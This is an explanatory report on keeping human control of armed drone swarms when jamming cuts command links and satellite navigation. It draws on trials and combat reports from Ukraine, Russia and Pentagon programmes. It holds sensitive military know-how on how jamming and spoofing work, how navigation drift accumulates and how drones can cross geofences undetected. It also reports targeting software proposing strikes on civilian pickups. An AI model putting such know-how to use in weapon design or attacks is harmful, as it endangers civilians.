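# Human control of autonomous weapon swarms when communications and satellite navigation are jammed

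## What is an autonomous weapon swarm, and what does jamming take away from its commander?

An autonomous weapon swarm is a group of armed machines, usually drones, that coordinate their actions and can select and attack targets without a person directing each attack. Armies are interested in swarms because many cheap machines working together could overwhelm air defences, search a wide area or fight off another swarm. People normally supervise drones by radio, and the drones normally find their position using GPS or a similar satellite system. An enemy can jam both kinds of signal by transmitting interference that drowns them out. Engineers therefore try to build swarms that keep working without these signals, and the commander then has to rely on instructions given beforehand.

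### Swarms and things that look like swarms

Experts have no agreed definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses a working definition of several robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Estimates of the minimum number run from two to 40, but coordination matters more than size, and it needs no leader. In 1987 the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds simulated a flock in which every bird followed three rules: stay close to the others, avoid bumping into them and match their speed. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes these rules as central to most experimental swarms. Weapons in a swarm also divide tasks among themselves. In US Air Force trials in 2021, four bombs dropped together communicated to decide which would hit which target.

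Much of what the news media call a swarm lacks this. In June 2025 Iran sent more than 100 drones towards Israel, among them Shahed-136s, whose crews load the route before launch. A Shahed generally cannot report back or receive a new course, so the attack was a salvo that relied on numbers. Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics used 1,218 drones, but an external computer controlled all of them. When Turkey struck a Syrian military convoy with what reporters called a swarm, people were flying the drones by remote control, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

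Jamming affects each of these groups differently. A Shahed salvo has no operator's link for an enemy to cut. Individually piloted drones lose contact with their pilots one by one. Only a swarm can keep coordinating after it loses contact with its operator, or split into groups that no longer share information about what they are doing.

It is disputed whether any army has fielded a swarm. Kallenborn, in *Swarming Drones*, counts Israel's use of drones in May 2021 as the first swarm in combat. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, report that they have seen no true swarm anywhere. They require the group to keep a shared picture of events and decide jointly, with no central controller, so they exclude teams in which follower drones copy a leader. Bates runs a company that sells software for this kind of swarming. For questions of human control, a looser definition that includes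 leader-follower teams seems more useful, since those teams already make choices that no operator makes.

### Who chooses the target?

Swarming describes how machines work together, while autonomy, in the military sense, concerns who selects the target, so even a single drone can be autonomous. The most widely used vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on such weapons. Other countries have not agreed to it, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

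An example from Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* can illustrate all three American categories. In it, a brigade launches a swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier.

As described, this is a semi-autonomous weapon system, meaning one intended to engage only targets that a person has selected. Here, an officer selected the formation. The system remains semi-autonomous even if the drones themselves fly there, find the tanks, divide them up and home in on them. The directive lets the officer select a "specific target group" instead of each tank, provided the group is discrete. A whole class of targets, such as every tank of a given model, doesn't qualify.

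If the brigade instead sends the same drones to attack whatever tanks they find in a stretch of countryside, the drones select the targets, so they are an autonomous weapon system. If an officer watches the attack on a screen and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable, the system is an operator-supervised weapon. It is still autonomous, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes.

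Jamming almost immediately ends human supervision of an operator-supervised swarm, because the officer can no longer intervene, even though the hardware and orders stay the same. A semi-autonomous swarm can also become autonomous when jammed, even though a human chose its target before launch. In the Just Security example, the tanks scatter to seek cover before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment. An officer with a working link could look again and choose again, but a jammed swarm has to either give up or work out for itself which tanks count as targets. If it does the latter, it is selecting targets and has become an autonomous weapon without any change to its software.

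The categories also depend as much on policy as on engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each engagement. Such a requirement works only while the drone can communicate with its operator.

### Three signals

The command link carries orders from the human operator to the swarm, and pictures, positions and status reports back to the operator. The drones use the inter-drone link to share what they have seen, keep their distance from one another and decide who does what. Satellite navigation is a one-way broadcast from which each drone calculates its position, speed and the exact time.

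If the brigade loses only the command link, the drones can still determine their positions and coordinate with each other. They will carry out their last orders competently, even if those orders are out of date. Bates and Quick treat this as the mark of a good swarm. In their imagined battle, the better side's drones keep a common picture over short-range connections while the enemy jams their communications with headquarters. This helps the drones complete the mission, but it doesn't let an officer who has changed their mind give new orders.

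If jamming blocks only satellite navigation, the drones' estimates of their position may go wrong, but the officer can still see from the video that they are over the wrong valley and turn them round.

Without the inter-drone link, two drones may attack the same tank while another escapes. Whether the officer can still reach each drone depends on the design. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe swarms in which commands go to one central robot, to several squad leaders or to every member. In a swarm with one central robot, the officer's orders would reach that robot but not the others. Drones can in principle also coordinate without radio, by watching their neighbours, as fish do, or by following a rehearsed plan.

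Losing all three signals does more harm than the separate losses added together, because each signal can partly make up for the loss of the others. If a drone drifts off course, no officer can see the error, and the drone cannot correct it by comparing positions with its neighbours or getting a satellite fix. Its geofence, the boundary stored in its software that it must not cross, is only as accurate as the drone's estimate of its own position.

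### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite navigation is the most fragile of the three because its signals, sent from about 20,000 km up, are so weak when they arrive. According to CPS-VO's lecture slides *Cyber Security of GPS*, a GPS satellite transmits about 25 watts, which its antenna concentrates to the equivalent of 500. Roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts reaches the ground, about a hundredth of the background noise in the receiver. The signal from a mobile phone a kilometre away is over a million times stronger, according to slides from UNOOSA, the UN's space office.

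A receiver can pick out a satellite's signal from the noise because it has a copy of the pattern the satellite repeats. It compares the incoming signal with that copy many times, until the matches add up and the noise averages out. Phones don't interfere because they use other frequencies, but a jammer transmits on the satellites' own frequencies and raises the noise until the pattern no longer stands out. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports that even a modest jammer on the ground can deny service across a wide area, and that reliance on GPS alone is widespread among small drones.

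Command links and links between drones have an advantage over satellite navigation because their transmitters are much closer than a satellite. As with satellite navigation, reception depends on how strong the wanted signal is relative to the interference at the receiver. A command link has a receiver at each end, so it can fail in one direction while still working in the other. If interference overwhelms the drone's receiver but not the operator's, the operator may still see live video from a drone that can't receive commands.

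Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver takes for a real one. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) explains that a jammed receiver produces no position, and the navigation system can switch to another method, such as tracking its own movements or matching the terrain below. A spoofed receiver produces a false position. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) reports that jamming lowers signal quality steadily as its power rises, whereas spoofing leaves the quality suspiciously high for the power received. A drone that does not detect the spoofing will send its false position to the operator over a working command link, and the map on the officer's screen will also be wrong.

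### Four ways to lose control

"Loss of control" can mean at least four things here. The commander may be unable to see what the swarm is doing, give it new orders, or stop it, or the swarm may do something the commander did not intend.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps distinguish these cases. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which depends on being able to change the goals and on a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A commander who cannot see has lost sensing, one who cannot send new orders has lost the ability to change the goal, and one who cannot call off an attack has lost the ability to intervene. In the fourth case, the commander has not achieved the goal, whether or not the loop works.

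Losing the ability to stop a swarm and losing the ability to give it new orders have different remedies. Commanders can arrange a stop in advance by having permission to attack lapse after, say, ten minutes unless somebody renews it. The permission then lapses even if no signal gets through. They can't do the same for new orders, which depend on new information.

The first three also do not inevitably lead to the fourth. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, but nobody says the crew has lost control of it. The shell lands soon after firing, roughly where the crew aimed it. A swarm out of contact may likewise do exactly what its commander wanted. But it may stay in the air much longer and make many more choices, which leaves more time for the situation to change and more chances for a bad choice.

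The fourth kind can also occur with every link working. The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. It lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications as possible causes of weapon failure, along with human error, software mistakes, decoys and faulty interaction between people and machines. In the tank example, the drones might mistake a row of tractors for the formation, and the officer might let the attack proceed because the screen is full of symbols marked "tank".

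A commander can lose control of a swarm that has no aims of its own. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through the behaviour of AI far below superintelligence, even if the AI gains no control itself. They also distinguish between levels of control. A brigade commander, for example, can lose control of a swarm and still be in charge of the battle.

### Why jamming pushes decisions on board

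The military case for autonomy starts with the weakness of the communications link between a drone and its operator. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call this link a "tether". Most of today's drones need a person to fly them, navigate, identify the target and fire, and most crash or drift off course if electronic warfare cuts the connection. A drone that can navigate, find its target and choose how to strike it doesn't need the link. An army that insists on remote control therefore risks losing its drones to jamming, and losing the fight to an enemy whose drones no longer depend on the link. Autonomy also appeals to militaries because sending hundreds of remotely controlled drones takes a lot of people. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a typical strike by one small piloted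 drone.

The argument is strong for flying and navigating but weaker for choosing targets. An operator can select a target while the link still works and leave the drone to steer itself through the last part of the flight (terminal guidance). Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 worked roughly like this: operators picked the targets, and onboard software took over where the signal failed. The method suits parked bombers because they stay where they are. The pressure to let drones choose targets comes from those, such as tanks, that move, hide or first appear after the link is lost.

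An army could refuse to give the swarm the decision to attack, and have it break off whenever it loses contact with its commander. The enemy can then defeat the swarm with a jammer. If the swarm continues without contact, jamming no longer protects whatever is below. The jamming also cuts off the only officer who might have noticed that the tanks had left and the vehicles now on the road were ambulances.

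## Which swarms have been used or tested, and what did people still decide?

The armed swarms used in Ukraine have consisted of a few drones at a time, and in the best-documented cases a person chose what they attacked. Larger groups have flown in trials or appear in unconfirmed reports. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell swarming software or from one side in a war, so it matters who makes each claim. It also matters whether anyone was jamming the drones at the time.

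In October 2016 the US military dropped 103 drones called Perdix, each weighing 290 grams, from fighter jets over California. Butson (2026), in *What Is A 'Jellyfish' Drone Swarm*, counts this among the first major demonstrations of a swarm. The drones had no leader and used shared software to organise themselves, adapt when their number changed and determine together whether they had finished a task. They were meant for surveillance, so nobody had to choose a target, and no jamming was reported.

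Kallenborn counts the drones Israel used over Gaza in May 2021 as the first swarm in combat. The Israeli military used them to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article republished in The Straits Times. It is unclear how the drones communicated with one another, and therefore whether they coordinated themselves or their operators did it for them.

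### Small swarms in Ukraine

Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company, had its first reported success in September 2025, according to The Straits Times. One operator controlled a scout drone and two bombers. The operator found a target with the scout, and the bombers then attacked it automatically. The company says it has also tested swarms of up to 25 drones.

Fink and Westlake (2026) report in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, many of them under jamming and without satellite navigation. They write as developers of such systems, so this is a company figure. The count must also include many missions that were not swarm attacks, because it starts 17 months before the three-drone success. A "supported" mission could be a single drone navigating by itself.

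Fink and Westlake say that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to attack, and that the software keeps drones working together when communications are disrupted. It's hard to see how both can be true once jamming has cut the command link completely. Presumably the operator decides while the scout's pictures are still arriving, and the bombers then finish the attack even if the link fails. The developers concede that there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence once communications begin to fail, and that autonomy can speed up the consequences.

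Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, makes a system called Pasika ("apiary") that leaves more of the timing to the operator. The drones fly themselves to an area the operator has set and circle there, communicating with one another by radio. They attack only when the operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud told The Economist that Pasika has been very effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individually flown drones. The article doesn't give the number of drones or the amount of jamming. As described, a Pasika group that loses its command link while circling has no target yet, whereas Swarmer's bombers may already have one.

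The American company Auterion has a much larger presence in Ukraine, with tens of thousands of its Skynode kits delivered, which let a drone navigate by itself and lock on to a target. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, claims that drones with the company's technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine (InternetUA, 2026, translating an article by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson). A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said they could not comment. Meier also says that hundreds of strikes used automatic target recognition, in which software helps identify the target. If those hundreds are part of the 6,000, recognition software played a role in fewer than one strike in six.

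Manson reported in August 2026 that Auterion's drones in Ukraine attack singly rather than as a swarm, although The Straits Times had suggested that March that the company's swarming software, Nemyx, might already be in use there. Meier says that a human commander always checks a target found by the software before letting the drone strike, although the technology could already strike without that check.

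Many other drones can now finish an attack without the operator. Charter 97 (2026), summarising a report in The New York Times, describes Ukrainian units using jamming-resistant drones that can complete the final stage this way. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) gives a similar summary and says that both armies have drones that sometimes fly the last seconds by themselves. If the link fails at that point, the operator has still chosen the target but can no longer abort the attack, for instance if someone walks into view.

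The evidence for much bigger combat swarms is weak. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. Swarms may have played a role, but individual pilots could equally have flown the drones. The evidence for the "jellyfish" reported over Iran is even weaker. After the loss of a US F-15E fighter, its pilot described large drones with smaller ones hanging beneath them like tentacles, all moving as one. He had a concussion from ejecting, and Butson reports that intelligence officials disagree about what he saw. Some Ukrainian analysts expected mature swarms of even tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because the radio networks that let drones share data are hard to scale up.

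### Who chose the targets in trials?

Manson watched an Auterion demonstration on a farm in Maryland, where five small quadcopters attacked a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator selected five patches of pixels on the tank in the picture from the lead drone's camera, then pressed a button. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosive, flew 200 metres and hit the tank's side one after another. If the tank had moved, each drone would have followed its own patch.

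The drones did less for themselves than one might expect of a swarm. The operator had chosen the tank and assigned each drone a part of it, so the drones mostly had to guide themselves over the last short distance. Manson's account describes no jamming. Losing the command link after the operator pressed the button would probably have changed little, since the drones needed no more instructions and there was almost no time for something else to take the tank's place.

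In January 2026 Auterion used three drones to destroy three inflatable tanks in a live strike at a National Guard base in Florida. In Defense and Munitions, the company calls this the first live-fire test in which a firm has shown one operator making several lethal strikes at once with small, expendable drones. The operator chose the targets, and the software handled the flying and coordination. Meier says Nemyx has the drones attack in order of priority, and if one is lost, another takes over its target. *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese report from Kiến Thức, describes an earlier demonstration with ten aircraft of two types, also under human supervision. The company has since controlled two swarms of 11 drones each.

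The Florida strike was an early part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme that tests swarms from competing companies and aims to pass the successful ones to military units within 90 days. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026) reports that, under the Pentagon's solicitation, each swarm must have at least four drones and no central controller whose loss would stop the rest. The Pentagon also wants swarms that can navigate and communicate under jamming and without GPS. People should intervene as little as possible, but the swarm must stay under "meaningful human command". The solicitation doesn't explain how a commander keeps that command when the link is down.

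One requested feature would directly affect target choice by allowing the software's confidence threshold to be changed during a mission. This threshold is how sure the software must be before it classifies something as a target. Lowering it finds more partly hidden tanks, but also causes the software to mistake more lorries and tractors for tanks. A person with a working link can raise the threshold again after seeing repeated false alarms, but a swarm out of contact would have to keep the last setting or change it on its own.

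The Pentagon chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for the second round of trials, in June 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups, which were civilian and outside the designated area of operations, and human commanders rejected the targets. An unnamed Pentagon official told Manson that the software had probably fallen back on earlier training, in which it had learned to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert.

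This is probably the most informative result from any of the trials, because it comes from the customer and reports a failure. The software misidentified vehicles and also proposed targets in an area that should not have been attacked. The commanders caught both errors because the proposals reached them. The official did not say how often such errors occurred, which companies' drones made them, or whether anyone was jamming the links.

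The same official describes people in these trials as "on the loop", meaning that the software may find and attack a target autonomously but a commander confirms the choice. The phrase normally describes an operator-supervised weapon, which attacks unless a person vetoes it. A system whose commander must confirm each target before the attack is closer to a semi-autonomous weapon. While the link works, an attentive commander can spare the pickups under either arrangement. Under jamming, the drone attacks them unless it needs confirmation first.

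Lockheed Martin says its swarm software demonstrated both offensive and defensive capabilities in June. The Pentagon official told Manson that no single company could yet do everything required and that the department would have to combine several companies' work. Giving small drones enough computing power remains hard, and someone at another competing company said getting the radios to work properly can also be hard.

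The Pentagon planned a third round for September 2026, with the harder task of launching several drones from one launcher. A separate exercise with a similar name, Drone Crucible 26.3, took place at the same Florida base from 26 September to 2 October. ExecutiveGov's *Florida National Guard Tests UAS, C2 at Drone Crucible 26.3* describes troops there sharing their positions and drone video with distant headquarters. This sharing is useful for supervision, but it provides little evidence of how well a swarm behaves without supervision.

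Tests in Britain have concentrated on search and reconnaissance. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, reports that the army experimented for eight weeks with a swarm of eight drones intended for tasks such as reconnaissance. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes how Australian, American and British soldiers programmed swarms that picked out targets in woodland on Salisbury Plain. Picking out a target for a soldier to look at is a much smaller step than attacking it, even if the recognition software is the same.

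An Indian trial in June 2026 dealt more directly with lost connections. Business Standard reports that Tashi Network, which makes coordination software, and the drone company DroneVerse tested several teams of drones over 72 hours in a 20,000-square-metre area near Delhi. Each drone shared its state, planned actions and tasks with the others, so the group needed no central control station. When one drone left a simulated rescue because its battery was low, the others divided its share of the search area among themselves.

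In the attack scenario, drones searched for a target, reported it and asked a human operator for approval before coordinating the rest of the mission themselves. Tashi's chief executive, Amar Bedi, says most autonomous systems fail when the link to their controller is jammed, and that the trial "proved the opposite". The reported results don't support so strong a claim, because they don't include the number of drones or any description of jamming. The group could replace a drone that went home with a flat battery, but that is a different problem from interference that affects every drone at once. The drones also needed a working link to request approval.

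### Drones without a radio

Russia has gone further in letting drones operate out of contact. Its V2U attack drone carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, and navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports the findings of Ukraine's military intelligence, which thinks Russia adopted this method because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable. V2Us reportedly coordinate by sight, using coloured wings to show their order of attack. The intelligence agency also found a wireless adapter, which suggests at least some V2Us could communicate by radio.

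It is less certain whether a person or the software chooses the V2U's target. An analyst quoted by UNITED24 Media compares its machine vision to a self-guiding warhead, which could mean only that the drone steers to a target somebody has already picked. Ukrainian intelligence says the computer also selects targets. The reported order of attack fits that account better, because the software has to find several objects and rank them if the first drone is to take the most important target and the second drone the next. If the account is right, V2Us coordinate with each other and choose targets in combat, and none of the Ukrainian swarms described above does both. But the account comes from Russia's enemy and from examined wreckage, and neither reliably shows how a group of drones behaves in flight.

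The best-documented case of a drone making part of the targeting decision itself is a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026, The New York Times). People had programmed a small Russian Molniya drone to fly to a particular gas station. There it was to choose its exact aim point, probably propane tanks, which its software was trained to recognise. It crashed into a wall on the way in and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men.

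The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drones they examined had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have been following a fixed route. The stronger evidence was on the unencrypted computer, which the Ukrainians say held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone would attack. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the newspaper's account of the code relies on the Ukrainians' word. Meduza (2026), which summarised the report, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the report.

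That drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. They were probably not a swarm. They might have watched one another through their cameras, as V2Us are said to do, but neither Kramer nor Meduza reports this, and six drones with the same destination would arrive together even without coordinating.

It is also unclear whether the drone was an autonomous weapon system. A person selected the gas station, and the software decided which part of it to hit. That resembles the officer who selects a formation of tanks and lets the drones divide them up, which is semi-autonomous under the American directive. The drone would count as autonomous if its software was free to attack propane tanks it recognised elsewhere.

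Either way, nobody could have recalled the drone after launch, because it had no antenna. Local air defence officials say Russia was deliberately aiming at pumps and propane tanks at the gas station, so having a human choose the target didn't protect the people there either. The software may have contributed to the deaths mainly by steering the drone badly.

Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that a Ukrainian drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot had made test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). It was not yet in mass production. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reported that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target by itself, using a map that a person had drawn.

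### Flight, coordination and target choice

Armies have been quickest to automate flying, where the benefit is large. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. It also reports that the range at which drones can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. The longer range lets the operator hand over control further from the target, and perhaps further from the jammers around it, but the drone then flies for longer without anyone able to change the decision to strike.

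Coordination has advanced more slowly, mainly for technical reasons. Linking 30 drones by radio is much harder than linking three, even without enemy interference.

Errors like the one with the pickups are part of the reason software isn't given more freedom to choose targets, and policy is another. Meier says the software can already run the whole process, but that whether to let it is a political decision his company will stay out of. Some of the boldest experiments with target choice have used drones that work alone, or at least without radio, while swarms with working radio links mostly still wait for a person to choose. If an army let a radio-linked swarm choose its own targets, one drone could pass a mistaken target to the others.

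| What the software does | Reported in combat | Reported in trials |
|---|---|---|
| Flies and navigates | Widespread: over 100,000 missions supported by Swarmer's software and 6,000 autonomous strikes with Auterion's, by the companies' own counts | Part of nearly every system tested |
| Coordinates several drones | Swarmer: one scout and two bombers. Pasika: number not given. V2U: by sight, according to reports | Perdix: 103, unarmed. Swarmer: up to 25. Auterion: two swarms of 11 |
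| Chooses the target | Molniya: the aim point at a gas station that people chose. V2U: disputed. Ukraine's drone in Crimea: test strikes only | Swarm Forge: software proposed targets, including civilian pickups, and commanders decided |

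## How do drones navigate and recognise targets without satellites, and how do their errors defeat human limits?

A commander who expects to lose contact with a swarm can limit it beforehand, for example by allowing attacks only inside a marked area and only on tanks. The drones then have to apply both limits themselves. To do that, each drone needs software that can tell a tank from other things and, if satellite navigation is jammed too, another accurate way to calculate its position.

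### Measuring movement from a known start

Inertial navigation starts from a known position and tracks the drone's movement from there. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to get the drone's velocity, then adds up the velocities to get the distance and direction it has travelled. This works in darkness, fog and smoke, and it relies on no signal that could be jammed.

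The errors add up too. Suppose an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b. After a time t, the calculated speed is wrong by bt and the calculated position by ½bt². If b is one thousandth of g, the acceleration due to gravity, the drone is about 18 m from its calculated position after one minute and about 1.8 km after ten. A tilt of 0.06 degrees that the gyroscopes miss has much the same effect, because a thousandth of the pull of gravity then registers as sideways acceleration.

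More expensive sensors have smaller errors, but even missiles have this problem. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says Russia fits Iskander missiles with optical or radar seekers for attacks on bridges. According to the Romanian report *Fără GPS, dar tot ajung la țintă*, published by Adevărul, he explains that the missiles' inertial systems aren't accurate to a metre once jamming blocks the satellite signal.

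Visual odometry estimates movement from successive camera images. The software picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a roof, finds them again in the next image and calculates how the camera must have moved. Most systems combine this with inertial sensors. The error then grows roughly with the distance flown instead of the square of the time. A drone flying at 20 metres per second with a drift of 1% compares with the inertial example as follows:

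| Time since last good position | Inertial only, error of 0.001 g | Visual odometry, 1% drift |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 8 m | 8 m |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 12 m |
| 10 minutes | 1,800 m | 120 m |

Real drift rates vary a lot. *A robust baro-radar-inertial odometry m-estimator for multicopter navigation in cities and forests* (2024) cites 0.3% for well-tuned systems with cameras and reports 2 to 3% for a drone that used radar instead. When the researchers carried the radar equipment by hand, its horizontal drift was only about 0.5%, a difference they attribute to the drone's vibration. *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* (2026) describes a legged robot that ended up 20 cm off after 2,966 m, a drift of less than 0.01%. Besides cameras, the robot had laser ranging, which a cheap attack drone may not have.

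Some of the best outdoor measurements come from a German competition for drones flying without satellite navigation, described in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025). The course was 9 km long, and the drones had to stay below 25 m. Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 m autonomously. The winning team's competition flights covered 0.9 to 1.4 km, and its typical odometry error ranged from 8 to 53 m across flights. The largest of these errors was about 4% of the distance flown. The drone flew at roughly walking pace and was not under attack.

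Visual odometry needs light and distinctive, stationary points. Over water, the software may pick out waves, which move, and fresh snow offers few points. *Tightly-Coupled Radar-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2026) describes indoor flights in which darkness made the position estimates worse even when the drone carried lights. In the thickest fog, the camera images had no usable points, and the estimated position quickly diverged from the true one.

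Such failures are less dangerous if the software detects them. In tunnel tests with a wheeled robot, reported in *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026), dense smoke made the camera data almost worthless. Two systems that didn't check image quality used the data anyway and failed. A version that detected the smoke gave the camera less weight, relied mainly on radar and succeeded.

Blank surfaces give a drone's camera little to follow, so D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Not Losing Your Way*, had a drone drop markers and mark walls. This cut its position error by about 35% in a corridor. At the Ukrainian front, the problem can be as simple as cold. In February 2026, when temperatures had fallen to −20°C, a soldier told Wojazer and Vermaak (2026), in *Bitter cold complicates Ukraine's drone defence*, that drone cameras "just ice up".

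### Matching the ground to a map

A drone can remove accumulated drift by matching its camera's view to pictures of the terrain loaded before launch. The software looks for the place where the view fits best, and each successful match gives a new position that doesn't depend on the previous one. UA.News' *Russia has equipped the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems* reports that Russia has added map matching to its newer Shahed-type drones, after using it on smaller ones. Even Google's satellite images are good enough for basic navigation, according to Beskrestnov. Since summer 2025, Ukrainian long-range drones have carried modules from a company called Vermeer that compare the view with a three-dimensional map. Jammers can't disrupt this kind of navigation, though bad weather can. Fakti.bg's *Technological revolution in drone warfare!* calls such a drone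 invulnerable to electronic warfare because it neither sends nor receives signals.

Accuracy depends partly on how often the drone finds a match. In 2024 a Ukrainian system costing €200 to €500 made one comparison a minute and kept a drone within about 50 m of its route, according to Infostart's *Elképesztő új technológiával cselezik ki az ukránok az oroszokat* (2024), a Hungarian summary of an Economist article. That is good enough for reconnaissance but poor for a precise strike. A €1,500 system with added inertial sensors reportedly needed a match only about every 20 minutes. With the accelerometer error in the example above, a drone would be 7 km off after 20 minutes, so either this system's sensors are far better or something else limits the drift.

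Flying height also matters. One of the cheaper system's developers recommends 500 m, where the camera sees a wide area in reasonable detail. In the German competition, some teams tried matching satellite images from below 25 m, but Werner and colleagues call the results highly unreliable because roofs, walls and trees look so different from that height. Their own drone measured the heights of trees and buildings with a laser scanner and compared them with a height map. This reduced the error to 7 m on the flight with the 53 m error, but increased it by 1 or 2 m on two other flights where the odometry was already good. Over open fields there was little to match, so the drone mostly relied on odometry.

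The stored pictures also have to resemble the ground as it looks during the flight. Adevărul lists weather, light, changes in the landscape and poor reference images as weaknesses. Snow can hide roads and field boundaries, and shelling can flatten the buildings the software needs to match. Russian drones photograph Ukraine daily to build the database, and an aviation expert quoted in UNN's *Insensitive to electronic warfare, but dependent on databases* says the database needs images from different times of day. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026), which tested matching over four cities, found larger errors in places with few structures or many similar-looking ones. A river through one city made the drone's estimated heading less accurate.

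Navigation is even harder at night, because the drone has to match thermal images to a map made in daylight. *Lights Out* (Allen and Greeff, 2026) tested this on recordings from 6.5 km of real night flights. The large errors were concentrated where the scene was ambiguous. The average error is therefore a poor guide to whether a drone will stay on the correct side of a particular boundary, since its position estimate might be accurate over a town and badly wrong over the fields next to it.

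A bad match can also suddenly move the calculated position a long way. The winning drone in Germany kept many possible positions in memory and gave more weight to those that fitted the map. The positions often formed several clusters, because different places looked alike, and the software used the centre of the largest cluster as the drone's position. If that cluster is the wrong one, the drone still gets a single, definite position.

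Russia is also studying navigation by local variations in the Earth's magnetic field, which should in principle work at night and over water. But it would need a detailed magnetic map, and buildings can easily disturb the measurement, as they do with ordinary compasses. The compass on the drone that won the German competition was wrong by up to 30 degrees in some places. An uncorrected 30-degree error would put a drone about 500 m from its calculated position after one kilometre of flight.

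### Using the other drones

Drones in a swarm can measure their distance and direction from one another by timing radio signals or by watching their neighbours through cameras. The radio method needs a working link between drones, and the cameras need clear air. If one drone works out its position by recognising a landmark, the others can use these measurements to work out theirs.

Comparing estimates also averages out random errors. If nine drones have independent errors of about 120 m each, the error in their average position will typically be about 40 m, since it falls with the square root of the number of drones. But drones of the same model, using the same map in the same weather, will often be wrong in the same direction. If the whole swarm is 120 m too far east, the distances between drones are still correct, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Sharing estimates can also spread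 an error. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, 2026) found in simulations that one drone's false position could send its neighbours off course.

### How a drone crosses a geofence without detecting it

A geofence is only as accurate as the drone's calculated position, so drift can carry a drone across it while the software detects nothing.

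Suppose an officer sets the eastern boundary of the permitted attack area 50 m short of a village. A drone has flown 12 km with 1% drift and is now 120 m further east than its calculated position. When its software places it 40 m inside the boundary, it is really 80 m outside and 30 m into the village. The software therefore lets it attack, and the flight log, if recovered, will show no violation.

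The officer could add a safety margin by drawing the boundary further back. The inertial error in the example would exceed a 100 m margin in less than two and a half minutes. With 1% visual drift at 20 metres per second, this would take a little over eight minutes. A better design would let the margin grow with the likely error. On inertial navigation alone, a permitted area 2 km across would then shrink to nothing after about seven and a half minutes, and the drone would have to stop attacking.

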